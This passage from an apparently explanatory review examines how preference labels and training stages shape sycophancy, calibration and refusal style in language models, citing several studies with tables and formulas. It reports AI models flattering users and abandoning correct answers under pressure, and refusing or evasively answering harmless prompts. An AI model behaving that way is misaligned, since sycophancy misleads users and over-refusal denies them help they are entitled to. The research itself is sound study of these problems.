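| Some ask for a confidence score | Tested | Tested |

With the adjusted reward model and the new prompts, the expected calibration error (ECE) of a Llama 3 8B model on GSM8K was 6.44 points lower than after ordinary PPO, and its accuracy was 2.73 points higher. Adding the prompts while keeping the original reward model gave worse calibration than changing both. So it isn't enough to ask for confidence more often during reinforcement learning if the reward model still favours high confidence scores. The experiment didn't test the adjusted reward model with ordinary prompts, so it can't show whether that would have worked as well.

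## Sycophancy

Sycophancy means agreeing with or validating a user who needs correction. A common explanation is that human raters like to hear that they are right, so they choose responses that agree with them, and preference training then teaches the model to agree with users. If so, raters should favour agreement even when the user is wrong, and models should become clearly more sycophantic during preference training. The evidence on both points is mixed.

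### What the HH-RLHF labels reward

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) provided much of the early support for this explanation. It showed that five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to have written it. The assistants also often repeated users' mistakes about who wrote famous poems, even though they could name the right poet when asked. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

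Human feedback had gone into training all five assistants, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a cause in the labels of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each of 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether the response matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then used these features to predict which response the human rater had preferred:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{23} \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

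Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if response A shows more of feature $i$, −1 if B does, and 0 if they are equal. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much the feature matters when the other features are equal. The formula predicted 71.3% of held-out labels, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred.

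The formula adds the features together, so matching the user's beliefs has the same weight whether the user is right or wrong. Suppose that matching and truthfulness each raise a response's chance of winning from 50% to 56%. When the user is right, a truthful response that agrees beats a false one that disagrees 62% of the time. When the user is wrong, a false response that agrees and a truthful one that disagrees each win half the time. The regression therefore shows that raters like agreement, but it doesn't show that they prefer flattery to correction.

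Sharma and colleagues also found that optimising responses against the reward model used to train Claude 2 increased some forms of sycophancy and decreased others. When they used this reward model to pick the best of several responses, the chosen responses were less truthful than when they added a prompt in which the user explicitly asked for the truth. So the reward model sometimes favoured sycophantic responses over truthful ones, but its training data came only partly from people.

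### How a weak preference can become a strong habit

A 6-point effect looks too small to explain an assistant that apologises for 98% of its answers, but training may amplify weak preferences. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) attributes this view to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), which traces sycophancy to reward models that favour agreement.

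The standard mathematics of RLHF shows how amplification can work. Let $\beta$ be the strength of the penalty that keeps the assistant close to the SFT model. If training reached the optimum, the odds of an agreeing response $a$ against a correcting response $c$ would be

$$\frac{\pi^*(a \mid x)}{\pi^*(c \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(c \mid x)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,a) - r(x,c)}{\beta}\right)$$

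Suppose raters choose the agreeing response 59% of the time, which gives it a reward advantage of 0.36. Suppose also that the SFT model agrees with a mistaken user 20% of the time and corrects them otherwise. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal model agrees 26% of the time. With the same labels and $\beta = 0.1$, it agrees about 90% of the time. Actual training usually stops well short of this optimum, so these figures show the direction of the effect more than its size.

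Amplification works equally well in the other direction. If raters chose the correction 59% of the time, the model with $\beta = 0.1$ would agree with the mistaken user less than 1% of the time. The argument therefore explains how a weak preference can grow, but we still need evidence that raters prefer agreement when the user is wrong. We need the same evidence to justify subtracting a penalty from the reward of agreeing responses. A penalty equal to the reward advantage would cancel the effect, but applying it to all agreement would also discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right.

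### Agreement with valid and invalid claims

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separate warranted from unwarranted agreement. They had Gemini 3 Flash Preview identify the claims in users' messages and label them, for example as valid, invalid, contested or unverifiable. The model also rated how far each response agreed with the user, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation. On 299 responses checked by three of the researchers, it matched their majority judgment 92% of the time.

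They applied this method to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, a dataset in which annotators from five countries choose between four responses. For the table, they split each four-way choice into three pairs.

| Dataset | Margin | Preferred response more agreeable | Less agreeable | Equally agreeable | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | 35.5% | 24.9% | 39.6% | 18,060 |
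| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | 28.4% | 19.8% | 51.8% | 12,759 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | 15.8% | 14.3% | 69.8% | 32,891 |

The margin is the share of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. All three margins are positive, including when Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded subsets of the pairs. The grades for individual pairs are much less certain. Claude and the original grader picked the same response as more agreeable, or both called a tie, in only 54% of the pairs that all three models graded.

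Much of this agreement was appropriate. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted only inappropriate agreement, the margins shrank to 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. Preferred responses were also less likely to push back inappropriately, for example by challenging a valid claim. The differences were 2.5, 4.1 and 0.7 points, respectively. Part of the apparent preference for flattery is therefore a reasonable dislike of needless correction.

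The margins also vary widely with the kind of claim.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
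| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |

Chatbot Arena's voters preferred agreement with invalid moral claims by a margin of 23.4 points, which is the best evidence here that sycophancy comes from raters. This margin was even larger than the one for agreement with valid facts. HH-RLHF's raters only slightly preferred agreement with invalid moral claims, and Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable response. Some of these margins may be imprecise because the researchers included any category with more than 100 pairs, and the standard error at that size would be about 7 points.

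As with hedging, the mix of prompts can create a bias even with perfect raters. Suppose three quarters of users' claims are valid, and raters always prefer agreement with valid claims and correction of invalid ones. The agreeing response then wins 75% of the time. A reward model that can't tell valid from invalid claims will learn a bonus for agreement of $\ln 3 = 1.10$ points and apply it to mistaken users too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise a similar concern and recommend balancing preference data by the validity of the claims.

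### How much of the gap comes from prompts

The margins in HH-RLHF and Community Alignment differ by 9.1 points, and the two datasets contain quite different claims. In HH-RLHF, 91.7% of examples involve a factual matter, compared with 59.4% in Community Alignment. Moral questions and users' views of themselves are much more common in Community Alignment (30.2% and 37.0% of examples) than in HH-RLHF (12.6% and 13.3%).

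The mix of claims seems to explain little of the difference, because the margins also differ within each kind of claim in the table. Community Alignment has the lowest margin in all seven rows, on average 10.4 points below HH-RLHF. This average gap is unweighted and covers only selected categories, but it is at least as large as the overall difference.

The responses explain more of the difference between datasets. In Community Alignment, 69.8% of pairs were equally agreeable, so annotators had fewer chances to show a preference for agreeableness. When ties are excluded, the difference between HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena nearly disappears. The more agreeable response won 58.8% of the remaining pairs in HH-RLHF, 58.9% in Chatbot Arena and 52.5% in Community Alignment.

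If HH-RLHF had Community Alignment's tie rate, its margin would fall by 5.3 points, but by only 1.5 points if it already had Community Alignment's weaker preference. The similarity of the responses therefore accounts for an estimated 1.5 to 5.3 points of the 9.1-point difference in margin, depending on whether we change the tie rate or the preference first.

The rest could come from the raters or from what the researchers asked them to do. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers chose the more helpful response as if they had written the request themselves, while Chatbot Arena's users simply voted. Community Alignment's creators wanted to study how people's values differ, which may have encouraged annotators to judge responses more critically. Language doesn't seem to be the cause, because the margin in Community Alignment's English subset was just 0.7 points.

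People from one country also don't have a consistent preference for agreement. Among Community Alignment's annotators in the United States, the preferred response was 10.1 points more agreeable for invalid factual claims but 14.2 points less agreeable for contested claims about the users themselves. Both figures are uncertain because they come from only 125 and 89 original choices.

In Chatbot Arena, the preference for agreeable responses also varied with the user's attitude. For unverifiable claims, voters preferred the more agreeable response by 17.2 points when users seemed closed to disagreement and by 5.3 points when they seemed open to it. For invalid claims from users who seemed open, voters preferred the less agreeable response by 3.5 points. These differences may come from the prompts or from the annotators, because Chatbot Arena's users judge the responses to their own messages.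 To separate the two effects, other people would have to judge the same responses.

The importance of the claim had no consistent effect on the margin. Between low-stakes and high-stakes claims, it rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. Developers can't assume that raters are more willing to reward correction when the stakes are higher.

### Changing only the judge's instructions

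Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a training experiment with a model as the judge, but didn't train models on these human labels. They kept the judge and the prompts the same and changed only the rubric, so the experiment isolates the effect of the annotation instructions, which people and models can both apply in a sycophantic way.

Claude Opus wrote a rubric emphasising each of 20 values, such as empathy, courtesy and supportiveness. Each value also had a rubric favouring its opposite. None of the rubrics emphasising a value mentions sycophancy, but some come close to requiring it. The one for social harmony, for example, favours responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

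The researchers then trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct separately with each rubric, using the same 30,823 prompts from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. For each prompt, the model wrote eight responses and GPT-OSS-120B scored them from 1 to 5. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), converts each score into an advantage over the other responses:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

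where $r_i$ is the reward for response $i$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by $\sigma$ means that a small difference in scores can have as much influence as a large one. If the rubric adds one point to a single flattering response and the other seven have equal scores, that response gets nearly the same advantage as if the rubric had added four.

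After 1,000 steps, the models trained with emphasised values agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of test cases, compared with 37.89% for a model trained with a neutral judge and 36.93% for the models trained with the opposite rubrics. Relative to the neutral judge, emphasising the values raised inappropriate agreement by about 2 points, and suppressing them lowered it by about 1.

The gap was positive for all 20 values, which is very unlikely to happen by chance alone. It grew from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000. Supportiveness had the largest gap, at 5.98 points. Its emphasised rubric rewarded responses that validated the user's views and penalised those that challenged them.

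Bhattacharjee and colleagues deliberately chose values likely to encourage sycophancy. Claude 4 Sonnet first rated 3,602 values and groups of values, drawn from real conversations with AI, for this risk. For 200 of the riskier and more common ones, it then predicted whether a judge who strongly prioritised the value would prefer a sycophantic or an appropriate response in 20 scenarios. The researchers drew the final 20 values from those for which it predicted a preference for the sycophantic response at least 85% of the time.

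Results for 20 randomly chosen values were mixed. Emphasising self-expression or awareness of context increased inappropriate agreement, while emphasising clinical precision, intellectual objectivity or realistic expectations reduced it. The experiment shows that a rubric can unintentionally make a model more sycophantic, but it doesn't show that typical rubrics have this effect.

The test can't show whether the less sycophantic models had better judgment, because its roughly 3,300 messages were all written to tempt a model into agreeing and none contains a valid claim. A model that argued with everyone would score perfectly. Several of the opposite rubrics reward blunt correction, so some of the models trained on them may simply have become more argumentative.

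The wording of the test messages had a much larger effect than the rubrics. On average, 14 existing assistants, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus, agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of those from users who seemed open to it. Adding a short profile of the user directly before the message raised the average rate by 7.0 points, with increases from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of a different person had little effect.

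### Sycophancy before preference training

If human raters were the main cause, sycophancy should rise sharply when preference training begins. Yang and colleagues tested this by measuring SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B after each stage of training. They used three tests:

- SycEval counts how often a model abandons a correct answer to a maths or medical question after the user insists on a wrong one, sometimes with an invented citation.
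- The opinion test, from work by Perez and colleagues, gives the user's background and views, then measures how often the model takes the user's side. A score of 50% is neutral.
- ELEPHANT measures whether the model validates users who ask for personal advice, avoids giving them direct guidance and accepts their framing of the situation.

| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
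|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
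| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In every row, the SFT model's score is at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. On ELEPHANT, most of the increase came during or before SFT. On SycEval, by contrast, all three base models abandoned correct answers more often than their SFT versions did.

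These results are good evidence that preference training isn't necessary for sycophancy. They are much weaker evidence about human raters, because none of the three model families relies on human preference labels. GPT models judged most of Tülu 3's pairs and half of OLMo 3's, while SmolLM3 uses a version of Tülu 3's preference data. *Don't Blame The Preferences* therefore didn't test the human preferences that people usually blame for sycophancy. Testing their effect would require training the same SFT model on human and model labels for the same pairs.

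The 92% figure also makes preference training look less important than it sometimes was. On the opinion test, Tülu 3's score rose from 84.8% after SFT to 92.0% after preference training. The SFT model's bias, measured from the neutral score of 50%, was only 83% of the preference-trained model's, and preference training accounted for more than a third of the total increase from the base model. OLMo 3's largest increase on this test, 11.7 points, came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, after preference training.

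Some changes are larger than the averages suggest. ELEPHANT includes Reddit posts whose posters the community judged to be in the wrong. Preference training made OLMo 3 validate these posters more often (87.6%, up from 74.0%) but accept their framing less often (70.5%, down from 87.7%). An assistant can become warmer towards users while challenging their account more, and a single sycophancy score would show little change because the two shifts offset each other.

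Yang and colleagues also report how people answered ELEPHANT's questions, a rare comparison of human and model responses to the same prompts. On open-ended advice questions, GPT-4o judged that 19.3% of human answers validated the user emotionally, compared with 60.7% to 88.7% of answers from the three final models. Human answers avoided direct guidance 18.7% of the time, and the models' answers 87.4% to 93.8% of the time. Some of the validation may be kind and appropriate. Fine-tuning on human answers like these might reduce both behaviors, but the comparison doesn't include any models trained that way.

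### Which datasets resemble sycophancy

To see which data might teach sycophancy, Yang and colleagues looked for a direction in each model's internal activations. They took 450 questions from the opinion test and recorded the activations when the model's answer agreed with the user and when it disagreed. The average difference between the two gives a direction $v$. They then scored each training response $x$ by its projection,

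$$s(x) = (\bar{a}(x) - \mu)\cdot \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

where $\bar{a}(x)$ is the average activation over the response and $\mu$ is the average over all the training data they sampled. A positive score means that the response lies further in the sycophantic direction than the average training text does.

The table gives some of the scores for SmolLM3.

| Data | Stage | Average projection |
|---|---|---|
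| Summaries of emails and other texts | SFT | +0.092 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | SFT | +0.068 |
| Rewritten texts | SFT | +0.063 |
| Tülu 3 preference prompts with Qwen3 responses | Preference | +0.047 |
| Tülu 3's persona-based instructions | SFT | +0.040 |
| Everyday conversations | SFT | +0.024 |
| Tülu 3 preference mixture | Preference | +0.012 |

In all three families, the four highest-scoring datasets came from SFT. SFT and preference data had equal average scores in SmolLM3 (0.025), but SFT data scored higher in Tülu 3 (0.014 against 0.001) and preference data scored higher in OLMo 3 (0.066 against 0.052). Yang and colleagues conclude that SFT probably exposed the models to more sycophancy overall, because they saw many more SFT examples than preference examples.

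Data built from personas scored especially high. Tülu 3's persona-based school maths problems scored highest for OLMo 3, and its harder persona-based maths problems scored highest for Tülu 3. The lowest-scoring SFT dataset for Tülu 3 was OpenAssistant, whose answers came from volunteers. The persona datasets pair GPT-4o's answers with maths problems, while OpenAssistant pairs human answers with ordinary questions. Because both the source and the prompts differ, this comparison doesn't establish that GPT-4o's answers teach flattery and human answers don't.

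The high-scoring answers may not be sycophantic. A typical one from the persona-based maths data calculates how much Mr. Johnson will spend taking his three children to the pool, and there is no user opinion to agree with. Yang and colleagues note that high-scoring datasets tend to contain named people and cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun", while low-scoring ones are drier. The direction may therefore pick up a warm or personal style as well as sycophancy.

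To check the sycophancy direction, researchers added it to each model's activations and had GPT-4.1 mini rate the answers for sycophancy from 0 to 100. At the layer used for scoring data, this raised the rating by 26.5 points for SmolLM3 and 20.2 for Tülu 3, but only 0.8 for OLMo 3. For Tülu 3, the ranking of datasets also depended heavily on the model version. Scores from the base and final models had a rank correlation of just 0.18, compared with 0.91 for OLMo 3. The rankings for Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 are therefore not secure evidence of what taught those models to be sycophantic.

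Yang and colleagues acknowledge that projections don't establish causes. A high score shows that a dataset activates the direction, but not that training on it strengthens the behaviour. Retraining without the persona-based data would be a better test, especially if researchers replaced that data with equally difficult maths problems without personas. Even if this test ruled out the preference stage as a cause, human preferences could still be a cause, since many SFT answers came from teachers that had already been through preference training.

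The preference data may still contribute to sycophancy. In all three families, preferred responses scored higher than rejected ones, by 0.020 to 0.025 on average. This difference matters more than the average score because preference training acts on it.

That also limits what we can learn from the study's only check on human preference data. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, built from Reddit comments and their votes, scored lower than both the SFT and the preference data of all three models. Its comments may be less sycophantic, or they may just be less cheerful than an assistant's prose. A low average doesn't show whether Reddit voters preferred the more sycophantic comment in each pair.

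### How far a claim moves a model

Most sycophancy tests count how often a model changes its answer. Yao and colleagues point out that this count mixes up how strongly a claim influences the model and how firmly the model held its answer. They separate the two with multiple-choice questions, for which they can read the probability of each option directly. The model's lead is how far its own answer $\hat{a}$ is ahead of another option $x$:

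$$\text{lead} = \log p(\hat{a}) - \log p(x)$$

A claim such as "I think the answer is B" reduces the lead of the model's own answer over B. Yao and colleagues call the size of this reduction the push. The model can switch to B only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. If the same claim gives two models a push of 3, a model with a lead of 2 will switch but one with a lead of 8 won't, even though the claim affected both equally. Counting switches would therefore make the second model look less sycophantic when it is only more certain.

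The study measured 13 versions of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from five families, on four sets of questions. Post-training multiplied the typical lead by 2 to 20, depending on the model and the questions. Because of this larger lead, final models changed their answers less often than their base models when a single message contained both the question and a wrong claim, even though the claim pushed them at least as much.

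Base models already gave more weight to some speakers than to others. A professor's claim influenced them more than a claim from a stranger who is nearly always wrong. Yao and colleagues made ten such comparisons for each pair of base and final models on each set of questions, and the direction was the same in 196 of 200. This kind of deference can't come from preference raters, because base models have had no preference training.

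Merely mentioning an option, as in "One of the listed options is B", had between half and all of the effect of a professor's claim, so some of the effect is priming rather than deference. A test that counts every move towards the user's answer as sycophancy will therefore count some priming too.

The result was different in conversations, where Yao and colleagues responded to a model's correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", without giving a reason or another answer. Base models mostly kept their answers, though Qwen2.5 often gave up its least certain ones. Every later version abandoned correct answers more often than its base model, even when the two had been equally certain. The final models gave up their least certain answers more than half the time.

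Naming an alternative had an even stronger effect. When the first message included a wrong claim, later versions adopted the suggested answer on 12 to 52% of the questions they would otherwise have got right. When the same claim came as a reply to their answer, the rate was 61 to 100%. Most models were not much less likely to change answers they were more certain of. OLMo 2 changed all of its most certain answers at each stage after the base model, while Qwen2.5 Instruct, an exception, changed only about a quarter.

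Base models look sycophantic on SycEval but mostly resist a simple objection, possibly because SycEval's users always name a wrong answer. A model that is fairly resistant to doubt can still be easy to lead towards a particular answer. Llama 3.1 8B, the base model for Tülu 3, gave way in 59% of SycEval's challenges, and in Yao and colleagues' test it switched to a named alternative about half the time.

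The measurements cover only the first letter of a multiple-choice answer, so a model that reasons before replying might behave differently. There is also weaker evidence that SFT introduces the habit of backing down than that the habit appears somewhere after the base stage. Only the Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 families had separate SFT versions, and OLMo 2's base model stopped answering with a letter in the second turn, so its SFT version had no baseline.

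The SFT version of Tülu 3 backed down most often, and DPO reduced the problem. OLMo 2, however, backed down more with each stage of training. SycEval shows the same contrast between Tülu 3, whose score fell by 5.8 points with preference training, and the newer OLMo 3, whose score rose by 3.3. According to Yao and colleagues' summary, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* found that backing down grows mainly during preference training. Whether that stage makes a model more or less sycophantic seems to depend on the data and the starting model, so a result from one recipe is a poor guide to another.

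## Refusal style

A model can be good at choosing which requests to decline but bad at wording its refusals, or the reverse. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 models on about 1,100 prompts that sound dangerous but have a safe answer. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sorted the replies into full compliance, direct refusal and safe partial compliance, in which the reply helps but leaves out anything harmful. The table shows approximate shares for four of the models.

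| Model | Full compliance | Safe partial compliance | Direct refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.5% | 12.1% | 0.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 82.1% | 17.4% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 78.4% | 8.2% | 13.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 56.3% | 18.3% | 25.4% |

Mistral-7B and Llama-3.2-1B complied fully at similar rates. When they didn't comply fully, Mistral almost always gave a partial answer, while Llama refused outright 62% of the time.

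Wording is much harder to measure than the decision to refuse. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), two people rated the same replies. Their agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.85 on whether a reply was a refusal, but only 0.20 on whether it was psychologically well grounded and 0.29 on whether it was relevant. Model judges also gave higher marks for psychological grounding than either person did. It's easier to agree on the reason given for a refusal. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to classify 3,200 replies and found that most models justify their refusals on ethical grounds, which shifts the blame onto the user.

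### Constitutional AI and evasive answers

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known attempt to change how a model refuses. Anthropic's earlier assistant, trained on human labels, often met sensitive questions with stock replies such as "I can't answer that", and it could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request. The paper attributes this to the crowdworkers who labeled the data, because they rewarded evasive answers to harmful prompts.

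The researchers had asked the crowdworkers only to choose the more harmless response, and an evasive answer is completely harmless. Bai and colleagues think this probably produced a lot of data favouring evasiveness. Another possible cause they mention is that workers had to pick the more harmful response at each step of a conversation. Such labels may have taught the model what to avoid without showing it a good alternative.

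Their new method replaced the human labels for harmlessness with a model's:

1. An assistant trained only to be helpful answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. It then criticised and rewrote each answer four times, each time following a principle drawn at random from a list of 16.
2. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.
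3. The fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each harmful prompt, and another model chose between them according to a random principle. One principle asks which response a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.
4. The researchers trained a reward model on these 182,831 AI labels and 135,296 human labels for helpfulness, then used it for reinforcement learning.

Bai and colleagues report, with sample responses, that the resulting assistant is "virtually never evasive" and often explains its objections. The comparison with the human-feedback assistant can't show that the AI labels caused the change, because several other things changed too.

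| | Human-feedback assistant | Constitutional AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Judge of harmlessness | Crowdworkers | A model |
| Instructions to the judge | Choose the more harmless response | 16 written principles |
| Starting point for reinforcement learning | Pretrained model | Model fine-tuned on rewritten answers |
| Judge of helpfulness | Crowdworkers | Crowdworkers |
| Prompts for reinforcement learning | Same set | Same set |

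The instructions changed when a model replaced crowdworkers as the judge because the researchers wanted human oversight of harmlessness to come entirely from the principles. They could have separated the effects of the judge and the instructions by giving crowdworkers the same principles. The starting point may matter as much as either, since the rewritten answers used for SFT were already rarely evasive before a model compared any responses. Some of the improvement may therefore come from SFT rather than the preference labels.

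There is some evidence that instructions alone can change what people reward. For the final tests, Bai and colleagues told workers to prefer a reply that explained the problem over an evasive one if both were similarly harmless. The assistant trained for harmlessness still beat the helpful-only one on harmlessness, but by a much smaller margin than under the old instructions. The harmlessness rating of the assistant trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness also fell late in training. The researchers suspect it was becoming more evasive and workers now marked this down. However, the workers also came from a different company, and the new instructions favoured the kind of reply that Constitutional AI was designed to produce.

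Bai and colleagues also kept a model as the judge but rewrote its principles to discourage overreacting and accusing the user, which seemed to improve the assistant's behaviour. This comes closest to isolating the effect of the instructions, but it is only an informal observation. Lee and colleagues found that RLAIF outperformed RLHF on harmless dialogue, but that doesn't settle the question either, because their measure counts an evasive reply as harmless.

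### How stock phrases spread

SFT can easily teach a model a stock refusal, because the loss rewards predicting the exact words in the training responses. Suppose 40% of a teacher's refusals open with "I'm sorry, but I can't", and the rest use a dozen less common openings. A student that fits this data perfectly will use the phrase in 40% of its refusals if it samples from its predicted probabilities. If it always picks the most likely next word, as developers often have models do in tests, it may use the phrase every time and sound more repetitive than the teacher. A group of human writers would probably vary their openings more, but a student trained on their refusals could still repeat the most common one if it always picks the most likely word.

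The opening also affects the decision to refuse, since a model that has written "I'm sorry, but" seldom goes on to help. Some researchers think that safety training mostly changes these first few words. To test this, Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 refusals and measured how far each model's predictions differed from its base model's at every token:

$$D_k = D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

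Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<k}$ is the refusal before token $k$, and $D_k$ is zero if the two models predict the next token identically. After the first five tokens, the Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B versions fine-tuned on the team's own data still differed strongly from their base models, and by much more than the official assistants did.

This fits the idea that the official training mainly taught an opening. But the team's data teach models to avoid direct refusals, so the team's models may instead have differed from the base model because they tended to move away from the refusal they had been given. The measure also doesn't count copied phrases. A direct test would be to have two teachers answer the same prompts, train a student on each teacher's answers, and count how often each student's refusals begin with its own teacher's most common openings.

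In the same experiments, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama-3 8B base model on 12,000 examples from Tülu 3's SFT mixture, and it refused 42.6% of the harmless but alarming test prompts outright. After training on 12,000 examples from OpenThoughts, a reasoning dataset whose answers come from DeepSeek-R1, it refused only 2.7%. Neither version had any preference training, so the first must have learned to refuse so often from the SFT examples. Tülu 3's mixture includes safety prompts, so the difference can't be attributed only to who wrote the answers.

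Reinforcement learning can also produce stock phrases, even if they are rare in the SFT data. When Bai and colleagues trained their assistant for too long, it began to add phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to harmful prompts. It said something similar to a user who asked whether white people were superior. If a phrase slightly raises the reward on any harmful prompt, training can teach the model to use it on all of them.

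The form of the labels affects how strongly the assistant learns a preferred style. When the AI judge reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1, and the assistant learned to give more extreme responses. The researchers got better results by limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Under the usual formula for reward models, a 99% preference corresponds to a score difference of $\ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.6$, and a 60% preference to only 0.41. The limit therefore greatly reduced the extra reward for a preferred style without changing the judge, the principles or the chosen responses.

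### How users and model judges rate refusals

*AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) directly compares people's and models' preference labels on the same responses. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judged 49,938 pairs of responses that Chatbot Arena users had already voted on, all from conversations with a single prompt. A classifier with about 88% accuracy separated refusals, which give no answer, from disclaimers, which come with at least a partial one. It also sorted them by whether the reason was ethical, such as possible harm, or technical, such as having no access to current news.

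The table shows how often each kind of response won. The figures in parentheses leave out ties.

| Response | Number | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87,054 | 36% (52%) | 46% (51%) | 50% (52%) |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38% (53%) | 46% (50%) | 49% (50%) |
| Technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 30% (43%) | 43% (47%) | 44% (45%) |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% (14%) | 31% (38%) | 27% (32%) |
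| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% (26%) | 27% (31%) | 24% (27%) |

GPT-4o preferred ethical refusals nearly four times as often as users did. Part of the gap comes from ties, which users declared in 41% of these comparisons and GPT-4o in only 19%. Ethical refusals lost about equally often with both (51% with users and 50% with GPT-4o). The gap remains large without ties, but it is much smaller for technical refusals. The models therefore favor refusals more than people do mainly when the refusals cite ethics.

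Pasch also estimated the effect of each kind of refusal after controlling for length, similarity to the prompt, and the same features of the competing response. An ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 32 points with users, 12 with GPT-4o and 23 with Llama. A technical refusal lowered it by 20 points with users, 20 with GPT-4o and 29 with Llama. Users penalised ethical refusals more than technical ones, while both models penalised technical refusals more.

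This doesn't show that users would accept an ethical refusal if it gave a technical reason. Ethical refusals mostly respond to sensitive requests, while technical ones might respond to questions about today's news, so the prompts differ along with the wording. To isolate the effect of the wording, one would need to show people the same request refused for different reasons. More encouragingly for developers, users chose answers with an ethical disclaimer about as often as ordinary ones, so they seem to object mainly to not getting an answer.

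Users and models judged the same responses, so the prompts can't explain their disagreement, but a difference in taste may not be the only cause. Users were judging replies to their own requests, and someone who has asked for something harmful has a reason to vote against a refusal. GPT-4o was judging replies to other people's requests, using a standard judging prompt. Pasch doesn't claim that either side is right. Wedgwood and colleagues found that two newer judges, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also favour refusals of harmful requests more than people do. Claude was about four points less favourable than people to fulfilling requests that were only potentially sensitive.

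### What different datasets reward

Chatbot Arena's users don't represent human annotators in general. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, analysed seven preference datasets with the method that Wedgwood and colleagues later applied to model judges. They describe each record as the product of three steps:

$$\Pr(p)\cdot\Pr(r_A, r_B \mid p)\cdot\Pr(y \mid r_A, r_B, p)$$

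Someone writes a prompt $p$, one or more models write responses $r_A$ and $r_B$, and an annotator gives a label $y$. The responses limit what can be learned from the label. If both refuse or both comply, the label doesn't show whether the annotator likes refusals.

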